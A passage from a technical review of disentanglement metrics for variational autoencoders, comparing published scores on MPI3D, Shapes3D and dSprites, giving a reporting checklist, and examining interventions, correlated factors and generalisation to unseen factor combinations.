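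A proof in the appendix shows that, for the formula used there, if the encoder keeps some factors perfectly and drops the rest, D and C both approach 1 as the sample grows and only informativeness falls. No dimension helps to predict a dropped factor, so that factor's column of importances is close to zero and has almost no weight in the averages.

The captions that report a decline may come from a different scaling. The appendix leaves the importances unscaled, while the DCI-ES definition scales each factor's column to sum to 1, which gives a factor the encoder drops as much weight as any other. If an encoder keeps one of ten factors, D is 1 without scaling and 0 with it, because after scaling the single dimension has an importance of 1 for every factor. If the encoder keeps five and the importances for the dropped factors are spread evenly across dimensions, D is 1 without scaling and 0.35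 with it. Random-forest software often scales automatically, so two people can report these different values as "DCI" for the same model. Reporting informativeness next to D makes the loss visible, since informativeness drops under either formula.

#### Correlated factors

When factors are strongly correlated, MCC approaches 1 even for an encoder that mixes them, because a mixture of two nearly identical quantities resembles both. Correlation makes MIG too low instead. For an encoder that recovers every factor perfectly, MIG fell from about 0.8 with uncorrelated factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. These problems don't arise on MPI3D, where the factors are independent, but they matter on most real data.

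Joshi and colleagues did not cover discrete factors or encoders that add random noise. Five of the seven MPI3D factors are discrete, and every VAE encoder adds noise, so their numbers are useful as a guide to what can go wrong but not as corrections.

### Five scores on six trained models

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, mainly study what happens when one intervenes on a VAE, but they also computed five standard scores for six models. These are the averages over three seeds on Shapes3D, except that the DCI of DIP-VAE-II covers only two, because the third run gave an infinite value:

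| Model | DCI (D) | MIG | SAP | BetaVAE | FactorVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.867 | 0.089 | 0.231 | 0.227 | 0.996 |
| β-VAE | 0.805 | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.871 |
| FactorVAE | 0.749 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.238 | 0.802 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.681 | 0.049 | 0.083 | 0.227 | 0.778 |
| Standard VAE | 0.669 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.232 | 0.766 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.424 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.225 | 0.226 |

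DIP-VAE-II, which penalises correlations between latent dimensions, has the highest DCI, SAP and FactorVAE scores. The β-VAE has by far the highest MIG. (The text names the β-VAE as the leader on SAP too, but the table has DIP-VAE-II slightly ahead, well within the variation between seeds.)

The hexagon encoder had high disentanglement, a near-perfect FactorVAE score and a low MIG, so DIP-VAE-II may be spreading factors over several dimensions. It had enough dimensions to do so, with ten active for six factors. If so, it is a better choice than the β-VAE for someone who wants clean blocks, but not for someone who wants one number per factor.

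DCI, MIG, SAP and FactorVAE all rank the other four models in the same order. Roy and colleagues gave the β-TC-VAE equal weights on all its penalty terms, which makes its objective the same as the standard VAE's. The gaps between these two models' scores are therefore a rough measure of noise.

The six values in the BetaVAE column are strangely low, between 0.225 and 0.238, not far above the 0.17 expected from guessing. A high BetaVAE score should be easier to achieve than a high FactorVAE score, and Kumar and colleagues measured 0.81 for an ordinary VAE on dSprites. A problem in the implementation or in the classifier's training seems more likely than Roy and colleagues' explanation, that the score separates models poorly.

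Kumar and colleagues found a sharper disagreement between metrics in 2017. On dSprites, the first version of DIP-VAE scored higher than a β-VAE on the BetaVAE metric (0.987 against 0.957) but lower on SAP (0.19 against 0.55).

*Transferring disentangled representations* (Dapueto, Noceti and Odone, 2024) makes a larger comparison, ranking 5,400 existing unsupervised models with several scores. It also proposes a new score, OMES, which suits paired data because it uses pairs of images that differ in a single factor. For each factor and dimension, OMES takes 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two images' values. The result is 0 if the dimension does not encode the factor that changed, because the two values match, and close to 1 if it encodes only that factor, because the values are unrelated. OMES then penalises both dimensions that respond to several factors and factors that appear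 in several dimensions, with an adjustable balance between the two penalties.

The OMES ranking agreed closely with the MIG and DCI rankings, but only mildly with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE rankings. Dapueto and colleagues attribute the mild agreement to the fact that the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores hold one factor fixed and change the rest, while OMES does the opposite.

All these scores require labels. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* proposes an index for unlabeled data. The index is high when varying each latent dimension on its own changes a different part of the decoder's output. It is a sensible substitute for tables of measurements but a poor one for robot-arm images, because both joints affect the same pixels.

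### A checklist for reporting scores

1. Write out the formula, or name the software and version. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) describes D and C the wrong way round, and describes SAP as a comparison between the best single dimension and all dimensions together. A reader can't tell from the names alone what such numbers measure.

2. For DCI, state the type of probe, its capacity, and whether each factor's importances add up to 1. Always give informativeness with D and C.

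3. For MIG, state whether it uses means or samples, and how the information was estimated. If the estimator sorts latent values into bins, give the number of bins.

4. Give the number of latent dimensions, the number of factors and the number of labelled images. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI needed at least 500 samples to settle, and that MIG could not be computed at all with 50.

5. Say how inactive dimensions were handled. A dimension that no probe uses has a row of zeros, and dividing by its sum can make DCI infinite. This happened to Roy and colleagues so often on MPI3D that they left DCI out for that dataset. Report how many runs failed, because an average over the remaining ones may flatter the model.

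6. Replace the latent vectors with random noise of the same shape, compute every score again, and print the results next to the real ones. Do the same with an untrained encoder. For the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, also give the chance level.

7. Give the score for each factor as well as the average, and the spread over seeds. Where the factors are correlated, say how strongly.

8. If the model has blocks, put the block probes first. Use MIG, SAP or DCI completeness only to support a claim about single dimensions.

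## Running and reading a comparison on MPI3D toy

The MPI3D rig, which Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues built for *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, has a rotating table under the robot arm and three cameras at different heights. Black sheets keep out stray light, and three lamps light the inside evenly. The experimenters swap the 3D-printed object on the arm to vary colour (red, green, blue, white, olive or brown), shape (cylinder, hexagonal prism, cube, sphere, pyramid or cone) and size (about 65 or 45 mm across). Turning the table makes the background sea green, salmon or purple. One joint swings the arm about a vertical axis and the other about a horizontal one, each through 180 degrees in 40 steps.

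The photographs measure 512 by 512 pixels, the realistic renderings 256 by 256 and the toy renderings 64 by 64. Both sets of renderings use the rig's design files, so their geometry matches the photographs. Studies usually use all three versions at 64 by 64. When Gondal and colleagues trained six unsupervised methods on each version, the models reconstructed the toy images best and the photographs worst, so a good result on MPI3D toy is a result on the easiest version.

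### Twenty bits, unevenly spread

Picking out one image from 1,036,800 takes log₂ 1,036,800 = 19.98 bits. Each joint angle accounts for 5.32 bits, object colour and shape for 2.58 each, camera height and background colour for 1.58 each, and object size for 1. The two joint angles, out of seven factors, account for 53% of the information.

An average over factors hides this. Suppose one encoder stores everything except the two joint angles, and another stores everything except the object's shape and size. Both have an average chance-corrected accuracy of 5/7, or 0.71, but the first has lost 10.6 bits and the second 3.6. Adding up the usable information over the factors, in bits, shows the difference.

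The joints also account for most of the KL. If a VAE stores one joint along one latent dimension with σ = 0.1, a sample from that dimension is typically off by about 1.2 positions, and the nearest position is correct only a third of the time. This uses 2.3 nats. Getting the exact position right 90% of the time requires σ = 0.026 and uses 3.65 nats. The difference for the two joints together is 2.7 nats, more than twice the 1.1 nats needed to specify the background colour. A moderate increase in β could therefore cut the exact-position accuracy from 90% to a third while moving the reconstructed arm by only about five degrees.

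The reconstruction loss weights a factor by how many pixels it changes, not by how many bits it holds. The background covers much of the image and holds 1.58 bits. Object size and shape together hold 3.58 bits, but they change only the pixels around the edge of a small object. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) reports much lower disentanglement on the real-camera version than on Shapes3D, and gives the object's small area as one reason. Its VAEs also reconstructed the photographs badly, so the missing information may never have reached the latent vector.

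### How pixel differences arrange the latent space

Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, argue that pixel counting explains much of the success of VAEs on benchmarks like these. The encoder adds noise, so the codes of two images can overlap, and the decoder sometimes produces the wrong image. This mistake raises the reconstruction loss more when the images' pixels differ more, so training places images with similar pixels next to each other in the latent space.

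If pixel differences happen to grow as a factor's values move apart, the latent space ends up ordered along that factor. To test this, Michlo and colleagues changed one factor at a time and measured the mean squared difference between the images. The differences matched the order of the factor values closely on dSprites and Shapes3D but less well on Cars3D, which Michlo and colleagues suggest as a reason for the poorer scores on Cars3D.

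The table compares MPI3D toy with these three datasets. The last two columns show which factors change the pixels most and least on average. Michlo and colleagues did not include MPI3D.

| Dataset | Content | Images | Factors | Bits | Largest pixel difference | Smallest pixel difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D toy | Robot arm holding an object | 1,036,800 | 7 | 20.0 | – | – |
| dSprites | White shape on black | 737,280 | 5 | 19.5 | Vertical position (0.058) | Rotation (0.017) |
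| Shapes3D | Object in a coloured room | 480,000 | 6 | 18.9 | Wall colour (0.112) | Viewing angle (0.012) |
| Cars3D | Rendered cars | 17,568 | 3 | 14.1 | Direction the car faces (0.036) | Camera elevation (0.017) |

The full ranking for dSprites is position, size, shape, rotation, which is the order in which the factors appeared when Burgess and colleagues gradually widened the bottleneck.

Michlo and colleagues then built a dataset, XYSquares, on which pixel differences give no order. Each 64 by 64 image contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide, on a black background. Each square can occupy eight positions across and eight down, with no overlap between neighbouring positions. That makes six factors with eight values each, or 262,144 images. Moving a square always switches 64 of the image's 12,288 values off and 64 on, so the mean squared difference is 0.0104 however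 far the square moves, even if it moves across and down at once. Under this loss, each square's 64 positions are equally distant from one another, and nothing marks out horizontal and vertical as separate factors.

A β-VAE and Ada-GVAE both scored very poorly on XYSquares, even at the best settings found. Both models' scores improved when Michlo and colleagues reduced the spacing between positions from eight pixels towards one, so that neighbouring positions overlapped. Scores also improved when they added a second reconstruction term to the loss, which compares heavily blurred copies of the input and its reconstruction. Blurring spreads each square over the whole picture, so nearby squares overlap more than distant ones.

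Ada-GVAE's failure on XYSquares matters here because paired data was supposed to remove the dependence on luck. The failure doesn't contradict the identifiability proof of Locatello and colleagues, because the proof assumes continuous factors and a smooth rendering function, and XYSquares has neither. But many real factors are discrete too, including five of the seven in MPI3D.

Michlo and colleagues call disentanglement in VAEs "largely accidental", which seems too strong for paired data. In the 2020 study by Locatello and colleagues, Ada-GVAE scored far above an ordinary β-VAE on Shapes3D, although both used the same images and loss. Michlo and colleagues also point out that rotating the latent space doesn't change the distances between encoder means, so pixel distances can't explain why a factor lands on a single axis. A safer reading is that a helpful loss orders the values of each factor,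 and the pairs then help separate the factors from each other.

The joints of MPI3D probably lie between the two extremes. Neighbouring arm positions overlap heavily, but as the arm swings, the small object at its tip soon stops overlapping with its earlier position. Beyond that point, the object's pixels no longer indicate how far the arm has moved. Anyone planning a run can check this before training by changing one factor at a time in a few tens of thousands of random images and tabulating the average pixel difference against the size of the change.

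### Setting up the runs

1. **Build the pairs from the image numbers.** If the file lists the images with the second joint changing fastest and object colour slowest, the position of an image is 172,800 × colour + 28,800 × shape + 14,400 × size + 4,800 × camera + 1,600 × background + 40 × base joint + second joint, with every value counted from 0. Look at a few dozen pairs before training, because a wrong order still produces pairs, just with the wrong factors in common.

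For a fixed split that shares the object, one can build pairs by picking one of the 72 objects and then two of its 14,400 views. Adding some pairs that show two different objects in the same view can help guard against the reference ambiguity.

A varying split can be made by redrawing k randomly chosen factors, as Locatello and colleagues did. Redrawn factors sometimes keep their old values, so pairs with k = 2 differ in only 1.56 factors on average. The number of factors that actually differ should be recorded along with k, since SW-VAE and some versions of Ada-GVAE use it.

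2. **Hold out some factor combinations.** A random test set is too easy, because almost every test image has a training image that differs by one joint step. Leave out a whole combination as well, such as every cube seen from the highest camera. That removes 57,600 images. Make sure the redrawing step never produces one of them. The gap makes shape and camera height slightly dependent (0.06 bits of mutual information), so even a perfect split will show a trace of leakage between them.

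3. **Match the networks and the latent size.** Ten latent dimensions is the usual choice, or two blocks of five for a fixed split. The encoders should match too. Yao and colleagues gave their contrastive method a ResNet-18 encoder but kept the small convolutional network of the 2020 study for Ada-GVAE. Part of the gap they found on the complex-object version of MPI3D (0.42 against 0.11) may therefore come from the networks.

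4. **Match the training budget.** With batches of 64 single images, 300,000 steps make 18.5 passes through MPI3D toy. With 64 pairs per batch they make 37. Either give the single-image methods twice the batch or state the difference.

5. **Translate β.** Some code sums the loss over pixels and latent dimensions, and some averages it. Michlo and colleagues average, so their β of 0.001 with nine latent dimensions corresponds to 0.001 × 12,288/9, or about 1.4, on the summed scale. Two people who both report "β = 1" may have trained very different models.

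6. **Use at least five seeds, preferably ten, and report all of them.** Gondal and colleagues used three seeds and five settings for each method, 270 models in all, and the scores varied too much for them to say which method was best.

7. **Choose settings without factor labels.** For paired models, use the reconstruction loss on held-out pairs. The labels come out only once, for the final scores. Otherwise the comparison rewards whichever method had the most settings to choose from.

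8. **Report each factor separately, for both blocks.** Add R² for the two joints.

### Published accuracies, factor by factor

Few papers take that last step. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, are an exception. They trained six VAE variants without pairs and listed the accuracy for every MPI3D factor in every run. They also matched each factor with a latent dimension of its own, choosing the matching with the highest total mutual information, so that no dimension could stand for two factors. They then predicted each factor in four ways:

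- from its own dimension alone,
- with a linear probe on all dimensions,
- with a small neural network on all dimensions,
- with the same kind of network on all dimensions except the factor's own.

The table shows the results for the β-VAE, averaged over five runs and corrected for chance.

| Factor | Own dimension | Linear, all | Network, all | Network, without own dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
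| Object colour | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Object shape | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Object size | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Camera height | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Background colour | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Base joint | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Second joint | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The β-VAE kept most of the information about every factor, but seldom in a form that a single dimension or a linear probe can use. Only object colour and camera height come close to having their own dimension. Removing the dimension assigned to object size has little effect, so the other dimensions must hold most of the same information. The network's average accuracy over the seven factors is 91% before correcting for chance, which on its own would suggest a very good model.

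Background colour is unusual in that the network predicts it perfectly but the linear probe hardly at all, even though it probably changes more pixels than any other factor. Luck seems to play a part, because with another method, β-TCVAE, a single dimension predicted background colour with 99.99% accuracy in two of the five runs and about 56% in the other three.

Mahon and colleagues counted only exact joint positions as correct and did not report R², so the model could encode a joint angle quite well and still get a linear score of 0.14.

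The methods' scores differed mainly on object shape and the joints. The network identified shape 86% of the time from the β-VAE's latents, 59% from WeakDE's and 34% from those of a semi-supervised version of PartedVAE; chance is 17%. WeakDE and PartedVAE had both seen some factor labels during training. All three scored at or very close to 100% on camera height.

Reading the individual runs also turns up mistakes that an average would hide:

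- For β-TCVAE, the network's accuracy on background colour is 0.00 in two runs, the same two in which a linear probe scores 100%. This must be an error in training or recording. With 100% in those cells, the method's average would rise from 83.5% to 89.2%, close to the β-VAE's 91.3%.
- Two of the five β-VAE runs have identical linear scores for all seven factors, so one row is probably a copy of the other.
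- For PartedVAE, shape and background colour seem to have changed places. The table gives 100% for shape and about 80% for size, but only about 30% for getting both right, which is impossible.

Mahon and colleagues don't say which version of MPI3D they used, and they give its size as 103,680 images, a tenth of the actual number. This may be a typo, or they may have used a subset.

#### New combinations

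Their second experiment tested held-out combinations of size and shape. They removed all images with one particular size and shape, trained a VAE and then a probe on the remaining images, and used the probe to predict the size and shape in the removed images. They repeated this for six combinations. On a random test set, a probe on the β-VAE's latents got both factors right about 85% of the time. On the held-out combinations, its chance-corrected accuracy was 2.3%, and the other models' was zero.

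Mahon and colleagues conclude that the models are less disentangled than earlier work implied. But a fully supervised method, which had labels for every factor and scored 95% on the ordinary test, also scored zero. This suggests that the probe is partly responsible. If small cubes are missing from its training set, every cube there is large, so the probe can learn to label anything cube-like as large.

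They considered this objection and repeated the test with a linear probe, which they thought could not learn such a rule. But a linear probe can partly learn it by lowering its score for "small" as the latent vector moves towards the region where the cubes are. A cleaner test is to train the encoder without the missing combinations and the probe with them included. If the probe then succeeds, the encoder has stored the two factors correctly for objects that were not in its training data.

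### From the simulator to the photographs

MPI3D has two rendered versions and one photographed version so that researchers can test whether what a model learns in simulation transfers to real images. The encoders themselves mostly don't transfer. Gondal and colleagues found clearly lower scores when they trained a model on either kind of rendering and tested it on photographs.

*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with more supervision. Its method, DEAR, trains an encoder and a generator together against a discriminator, and on MPI3D it also used factor labels for about 100 images. The paper compared DEAR with a version of β-TCVAE that had labels too, and scored both with a variant of the FactorVAE score. Because the labels assign a latent dimension to each factor, this variant counts how often that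 dimension varies least when the factor stays fixed.

| Trained on | Tested on | DEAR | β-TCVAE with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic renderings | Realistic renderings | 0.954 | 0.580 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.958 | 0.579 |
| Realistic renderings | Photographs | 0.488 | 0.361 |
| Photographs | Realistic renderings | 0.557 | 0.344 |

DEAR loses about half its score when it moves from realistic renderings to photographs, even though Gondal and colleagues describe the two as practically indistinguishable by eye. An encoder evidently relies on details that people don't notice. Shen and colleagues did not test the toy version, which looks much less like the photographs.

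Settings transferred from simulation to photographs better than trained encoders did. Gondal and colleagues took the method and settings that scored best in simulation, retrained on photographs, and compared the result with a randomly chosen method and settings. The choice made on realistic renderings beat the random one 72% of the time, and the choice made on toy images beat it 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. With three seeds per setting, the difference between 72% and 78% is probably noise, but both are well above chance. A sensible plan for a real rig is therefore to tune on toy images, where the labels are already known, and then train from scratch on the photographs.

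### Diffusion and flow models on MPI3D toy

Since 2023, the highest scores on MPI3D toy have come from diffusion models and, in 2026, a flow-matching model, none of which uses paired data. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (Jun, Park and colleagues, 2024) is typical. Its encoder turns an image into several latent units, each a vector of 32 numbers. A diffusion model then generates the image from noise, using cross-attention at each step so that different parts of the image can depend on different units.

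Jun and colleagues added two things to this basic design. One moves each unit's vector a little towards the centre of its nearest cluster, so that red and blue objects, for example, form distinct groups. The other randomly switches off some of the shortcuts inside the diffusion network during training, because otherwise the network can recover much of the image from its noisy input and make little use of the units. The design had a DCI of 0.586 on MPI3D toy without either addition and 0.627 with both, so most of the lead over VAEs comes from the basic design. Jun and colleagues note that clustering suits discrete factors better than continuous ones, which favours it on MPI3D.

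The table lists these results beside those of Zhu and colleagues, who trained weakly supervised VAEs on the same images. FactorVAE is the name of both a method and a score.

| Method | Kind of model | Pairs | Source | FactorVAE score | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | VAE | No | Zhu and colleagues | 0.398 | 0.273 |
| FactorVAE | VAE | No | Jun and colleagues | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| DIP-VAE-I | VAE | No | Zhu and colleagues | 0.517 | 0.284 |
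| Ada-GVAE | VAE | Yes | Zhu and colleagues | 0.501 | 0.427 |
| SW-VAE, exact k known | VAE | Yes | Zhu and colleagues | 0.520 | 0.554 |
| DisDiff | Diffusion | No | Jun and colleagues | 0.617 | 0.337 |
| EncDiff | Diffusion | No | Jun and colleagues | 0.872 | 0.685 |
| Jun and colleagues' model | Diffusion | No | Jun and colleagues | 0.930 | 0.627 |
| Flow-matching model | Flow | No | *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* | – | 0.710 |

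The two rows for FactorVAE are a reason to doubt that pairs are no longer needed, even though the table seems to show this. The same method on the same images has a FactorVAE score of 0.398 in one paper and 0.152 in the other, where guessing gives 0.14. The DCI scores agree better, but those for β-TCVAE are 0.342 and 0.237, so DCI can differ by about 0.1 between papers even when the method is the same. EncDiff's DCI lead over SW-VAE is 0.13, which is too close to that difference to settle which method is better. Its lead over Ada-GVAE is 0.26, which is harder to attribute to differences between papers.

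A small 2021 study also suggests that a baseline's settings can matter as much as whether a model trains on pairs. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, an ordinary VAE with β = 1 and 12 latent dimensions had a MIG of 0.32 on MPI3D toy. Raising β to 4 reduced the MIG to 0.05, and most of the latent dimensions became inactive. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Ada-GVAE, which trains on pairs, had a MIG of 0.347, and β-VAE had 0.132.

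The models also receive different information. Ada-GVAE and SW-VAE receive pairs, and DEAR receives some factor labels. The diffusion models receive no information about the factors, but they work on images that a separate, pretrained network has compressed.

Latent size differs even more, and a larger code leaves more room to keep factors apart. A VAE in these tables typically has about ten numbers per image. Jun and colleagues don't give the number of units in their main results, but they used ten units, or 320 numbers, when they applied their additions to DisDiff.

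DCI and the FactorVAE score expect each latent dimension to be a single number, so Jun and colleagues first shrink each unit with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. This can hide leakage. Suppose a unit varies strongly with object colour and, in another direction, slightly with object size. PCA keeps the colour and may drop the size, so the unit looks pure even though a probe on all 32 numbers could still predict the size. The scores use a VAE's dimensions directly, without this cleaning. PCA can also lower a unit's score by discarding part of a factor that needs several directions.

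The version of MPI3D is the easiest difference between papers to miss. Locatello and colleagues used the photographs, Shen and colleagues used the photographs and realistic renderings, Yao and colleagues used a version with more complex objects, and Zhu and colleagues used all three standard versions. In Zhu and colleagues' results, Ada-GVAE has a DCI of 0.427 on toy images, 0.479 on realistic renderings and 0.401 on photographs, so a score labelled only "MPI3D" could come from any of these versions.

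A fair comparison between a paired VAE and a diffusion model would probe each of the diffusion model's 32-number units as a whole latent block, without PCA. The VAE would have blocks of the same size, and both models would train on the same images with the same combinations held out. The diffusion model could also use the pairs, since its design allows units to be averaged or swapped between two images, as Ada-GVAE and SW-VAE do with dimensions.

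## What a good score says about interpretable features

People who compute disentanglement scores usually want a latent dimension that they can read as "camera height", trust on new images and adjust to change the camera height in generated images. Most scores measure only how well the encoder's output predicts labelled factors on images like those in the training set. Anything beyond that is an inference, and researchers have tested several of these inferences directly.

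### Whether the decoder uses what a probe finds

A VAE is likely to use whatever a probe finds, because the KL term penalizes every nat of information in the latent vector. Keeping information that the decoder ignores adds to this penalty without improving reconstruction. But the penalty for a tiny amount of information is also tiny, so a probe can still read a factor from a nearly unused dimension. A probe can also read a factor from a dimension that doesn't affect the image but correlates with one that does.

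To find out what the decoder does, one has to change a latent value and look at the result. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* introduced a way to do this without labels in 2021. Take a latent vector z and make a copy, z′, in which dimension j has a freshly drawn value. Decode both vectors, encode the two resulting images again, and compare the new codes. The latent response matrix records how far each dimension k moved:

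M²ⱼₖ = ½ E[(hₖ(z′) − hₖ(z))²]

Here hₖ is the value of dimension k after decoding and re-encoding, and E is the average over many vectors. The factor of ½ is needed because the squared difference between two independent standard normal draws averages 2. Mⱼⱼ is therefore 1 if re-encoding recovers a change in dimension j exactly, and 0 if the decoder ignores the dimension. In a linear VAE, Mⱼⱼ is exactly 1 − σ², so it is 0.99 when σ = 0.1 and 0.75 when σ = 0.5.

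The off-diagonal entries show which dimensions depend on each other. If changing dimension 1 moves dimension 2 and vice versa, the two probably encode one factor together, such as an angle stored as a point on a circle.

With labels, a variant shows which factor each dimension controls. For factor c, the experimenter collects images that are identical except in c, encodes them, and draws the replacement values for dimension j only from these codes. If dimension j encodes no information about c, the replacements are all alike and produce no response. The causal disentanglement score adds up each dimension's largest response to any factor and divides by the sum of all responses. For two dimensions whose responses to two factors are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the score is 1.7/2.0 = 0.85, or 0.70 after rescaling so that the lowest possible score is 0.

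On Shapes3D with 24 latent dimensions, this score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 as β increased from 1 to 8, while DCI disentanglement rose from 0.49 to 0.73. The two scores largely agree, which supports inferring from a good score that the decoder uses the feature.

They disagreed about individual dimensions. In the model with β = 4, DCI linked dimension 4 to object size. Changing dimension 20 also moved dimension 4, but changing dimension 4 did not move dimension 20. The paper concludes that dimension 20 controls size and that dimension 4, which affects shape, only correlates with it, so changing dimension 4 would not resize the object.

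DCI was lower than the causal score for all eight models, and the paper suggests that spurious correlations of this kind are the reason. Some of the gap may also come from the difference between the two formulas. If half of a dimension's importance belongs to one of six factors and a tenth to each of the others, its DCI score is 0.16 and its causal score is 0.40.

The response matrix can also miss changes in the decoder's images, because it measures them with the model's own encoder. In the model that stores the arm's angle forwards for a low camera and backwards for a high one, changing only the camera dimension makes the decoder mirror the arm. The encoder maps the mirrored arm back to the same stored value, so the matrix shows no response. The variant with labels would detect this, since images that differ only in camera height get different codes for the arm.

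#### How strongly each dimension acts

Roy and colleagues measured causal effect strength, the average squared change in the decoded image when one latent dimension takes values between −3 and 3. They computed it for 90 models (six VAE variants on five datasets, with three seeds each), none of which were trained on pairs.

They report that models with better DCI have dimensions that change the image less. When they raised β from 1 to 16 on dSprites, DCI rose from 0.094 to 0.573, and the average effect of a dimension on the image fell from 8.1 to 3.1. This is roughly what one would expect from a higher KL penalty. In one run with β = 4, the strongest dimension's effect was about a fifth smaller than in an ordinary VAE, and the weakest dimension's effect was more than three quarters smaller.

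The comparison across different kinds of VAE does not fully support the paper's conclusion that the trade-off holds on all five datasets. The correlation between effect strength and DCI was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on Shapes3D, but 0.18 on CelebA (photographs of faces) and 0.49 on SmallNORB, neither significant. The paper had no usable DCI for MPI3D. Each correlation is based on only about five models. When recalculated from the published averages, the dSprites correlation drops to −0.42 without the β-VAE, and the Shapes3D correlation is −0.98 only without DIP-VAE-II, the model with the highest DCI (with it, the correlation is −0.92).

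Interventions can also miss a feature that the decoder does use. The VQ-VAE, which replaces each code with the nearest entry in a learned list, had the lowest reconstruction loss on dSprites but an average intervention effect of only 0.17. After a small change to the code, the nearest entry was usually still the same, so the image didn't change. Interventions, like probes, have to suit the model's code.

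### Whether the split survives correlated factors

Every factor in MPI3D varies independently, but factors in real data can be correlated, as height and foot length are in people. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models to study the effects of such correlations.

They first prove that correlation between factors can favor a VAE that doesn't disentangle them. The prior treats latent dimensions as independent, so a model with one dimension for height and one for foot length would also generate tall people with tiny feet, wasting probability on images that don't occur. If the factors are correlated, a model with this kind of prior can match the data exactly only if its latent dimensions mix the factors. For two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.9, the disentangled model falls 0.83 nats per image short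 of an exact match. The true axes outperformed rotated ones by a similar amount, 0.96 nats, in the earlier example, so the two effects could roughly cancel.

Träuble and colleagues correlated one pair of factors at a time and left the others independent. They trained the same six unsupervised VAE variants as the 12,000-model study, with 180 models for each condition. The parameter s below is the spread of the two correlated factors around a straight line, as a fraction of their range, so a smaller s means a stronger correlation. The score measures how strongly two factors share latent dimensions, and a higher score means more mixing.

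| Dataset | Correlated factors | s = 0.2 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites | Rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D (real images) | The two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The damage is large on Shapes3D and slight on the other two datasets, where the models already separated the factors poorly. On Shapes3D, one latent dimension typically encoded position along the line of correlation, with object size increasing as the angle increased, and another encoded departures from that line.

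DCI, MIG and the other usual scores did not reveal any of this. They showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, because they average over all the factors and most of those were fine. Among the 180 Shapes3D models with the strongest correlation, even the one with the best DCI mixed size and angle. When Träuble and colleagues computed the scores for only the two correlated factors, DCI tracked the problem, but the other scores still showed a weak trend or none. So a good average score is poor evidence that a model has separated two factors that correlate in the training data.

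#### How far pairs repair the damage

Training on pairs almost completely removed the entanglement between correlated factors on Shapes3D. Träuble and colleagues trained Ada-GVAE on pairs that differed in one factor. When that factor was one of the two correlated ones, they drew its new value from those likely given the other factor, so the pairs preserved the correlation. The models had much better DCI scores at every strength of correlation, and the scores were often perfect. Unfairness between the two correlated factors also fell, sometimes to zero.

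This works because a pair can show size changing while the angle stays the same, even when the two are strongly correlated across the dataset. At s = 0.2, a redrawn size still differs from the original by roughly a fifth of the range on average, compared with a third when the factors are independent, so the pairs provide a usable signal. If size completely determined the angle, no such pair would exist.

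The repair also held in a setting where redrawn values ignored the correlation, and in another where one factor caused the other and only the cause could take any value. All these experiments used Shapes3D, though, where Ada-GVAE already did very well on independent factors. Träuble and colleagues did not test pairs on correlated versions of dSprites or MPI3D, which are harder. The pairs also came from a simulator that could hold every other factor fixed, and a photographer of real people can't vary height while holding foot length fixed.

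A few labels can help after training. With 100 images labelled for the two correlated factors, a linear regression from the two mixed dimensions to the factors reduced the Shapes3D score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. Linear regression failed for some models and for factors with no natural order, such as colour. For object colour and size, a small neural network trained on 1,000 labels reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16.

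### Whether it generalises to unseen combinations

A model that stores shape and position separately ought to recognise a square on the right of the image after training on squares on the left and ellipses on the right. Two studies give some support for this. In the 2020 study by Locatello and colleagues, classifiers trained only on red objects did well above chance on other colours. Träuble and colleagues found that a model trained on correlated data could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that were missing from its training data, and that the codes for these images extended the grid formed by the codes for the training images.

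The strongest evidence against it comes from models that were disentangled. In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues trained networks on a task with more supervision than pairs alone provide. Each network received two images and the name of a factor, and had to produce the first image with that factor copied from the second. The typical models they examined had alignment scores above 0.95. The training images lacked whole ranges of factor combinations. On dSprites, for example, squares never appeared in the right half, which removed 122,880 of the 737,280 images.

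| Held-out combination | Dataset | Do the factors affect the same pixels? | Did the model generalise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares in the right half | dSprites | Yes | No |
| Pill shapes in half of the colours | Shapes3D | Yes | No |
| Cylinders in half of the vertical arm positions | MPI3D | Yes | No, but the errors in the code were smaller |
| Warm floor colours with cold wall colours | Shapes3D | No | Yes |
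| Cylinders and spheres on a salmon background | MPI3D | No | Yes |
| A circle in the centre | Circles (one shape) | Yes | Yes |
| A square in the centre | Simple (two shapes) | Yes | No |

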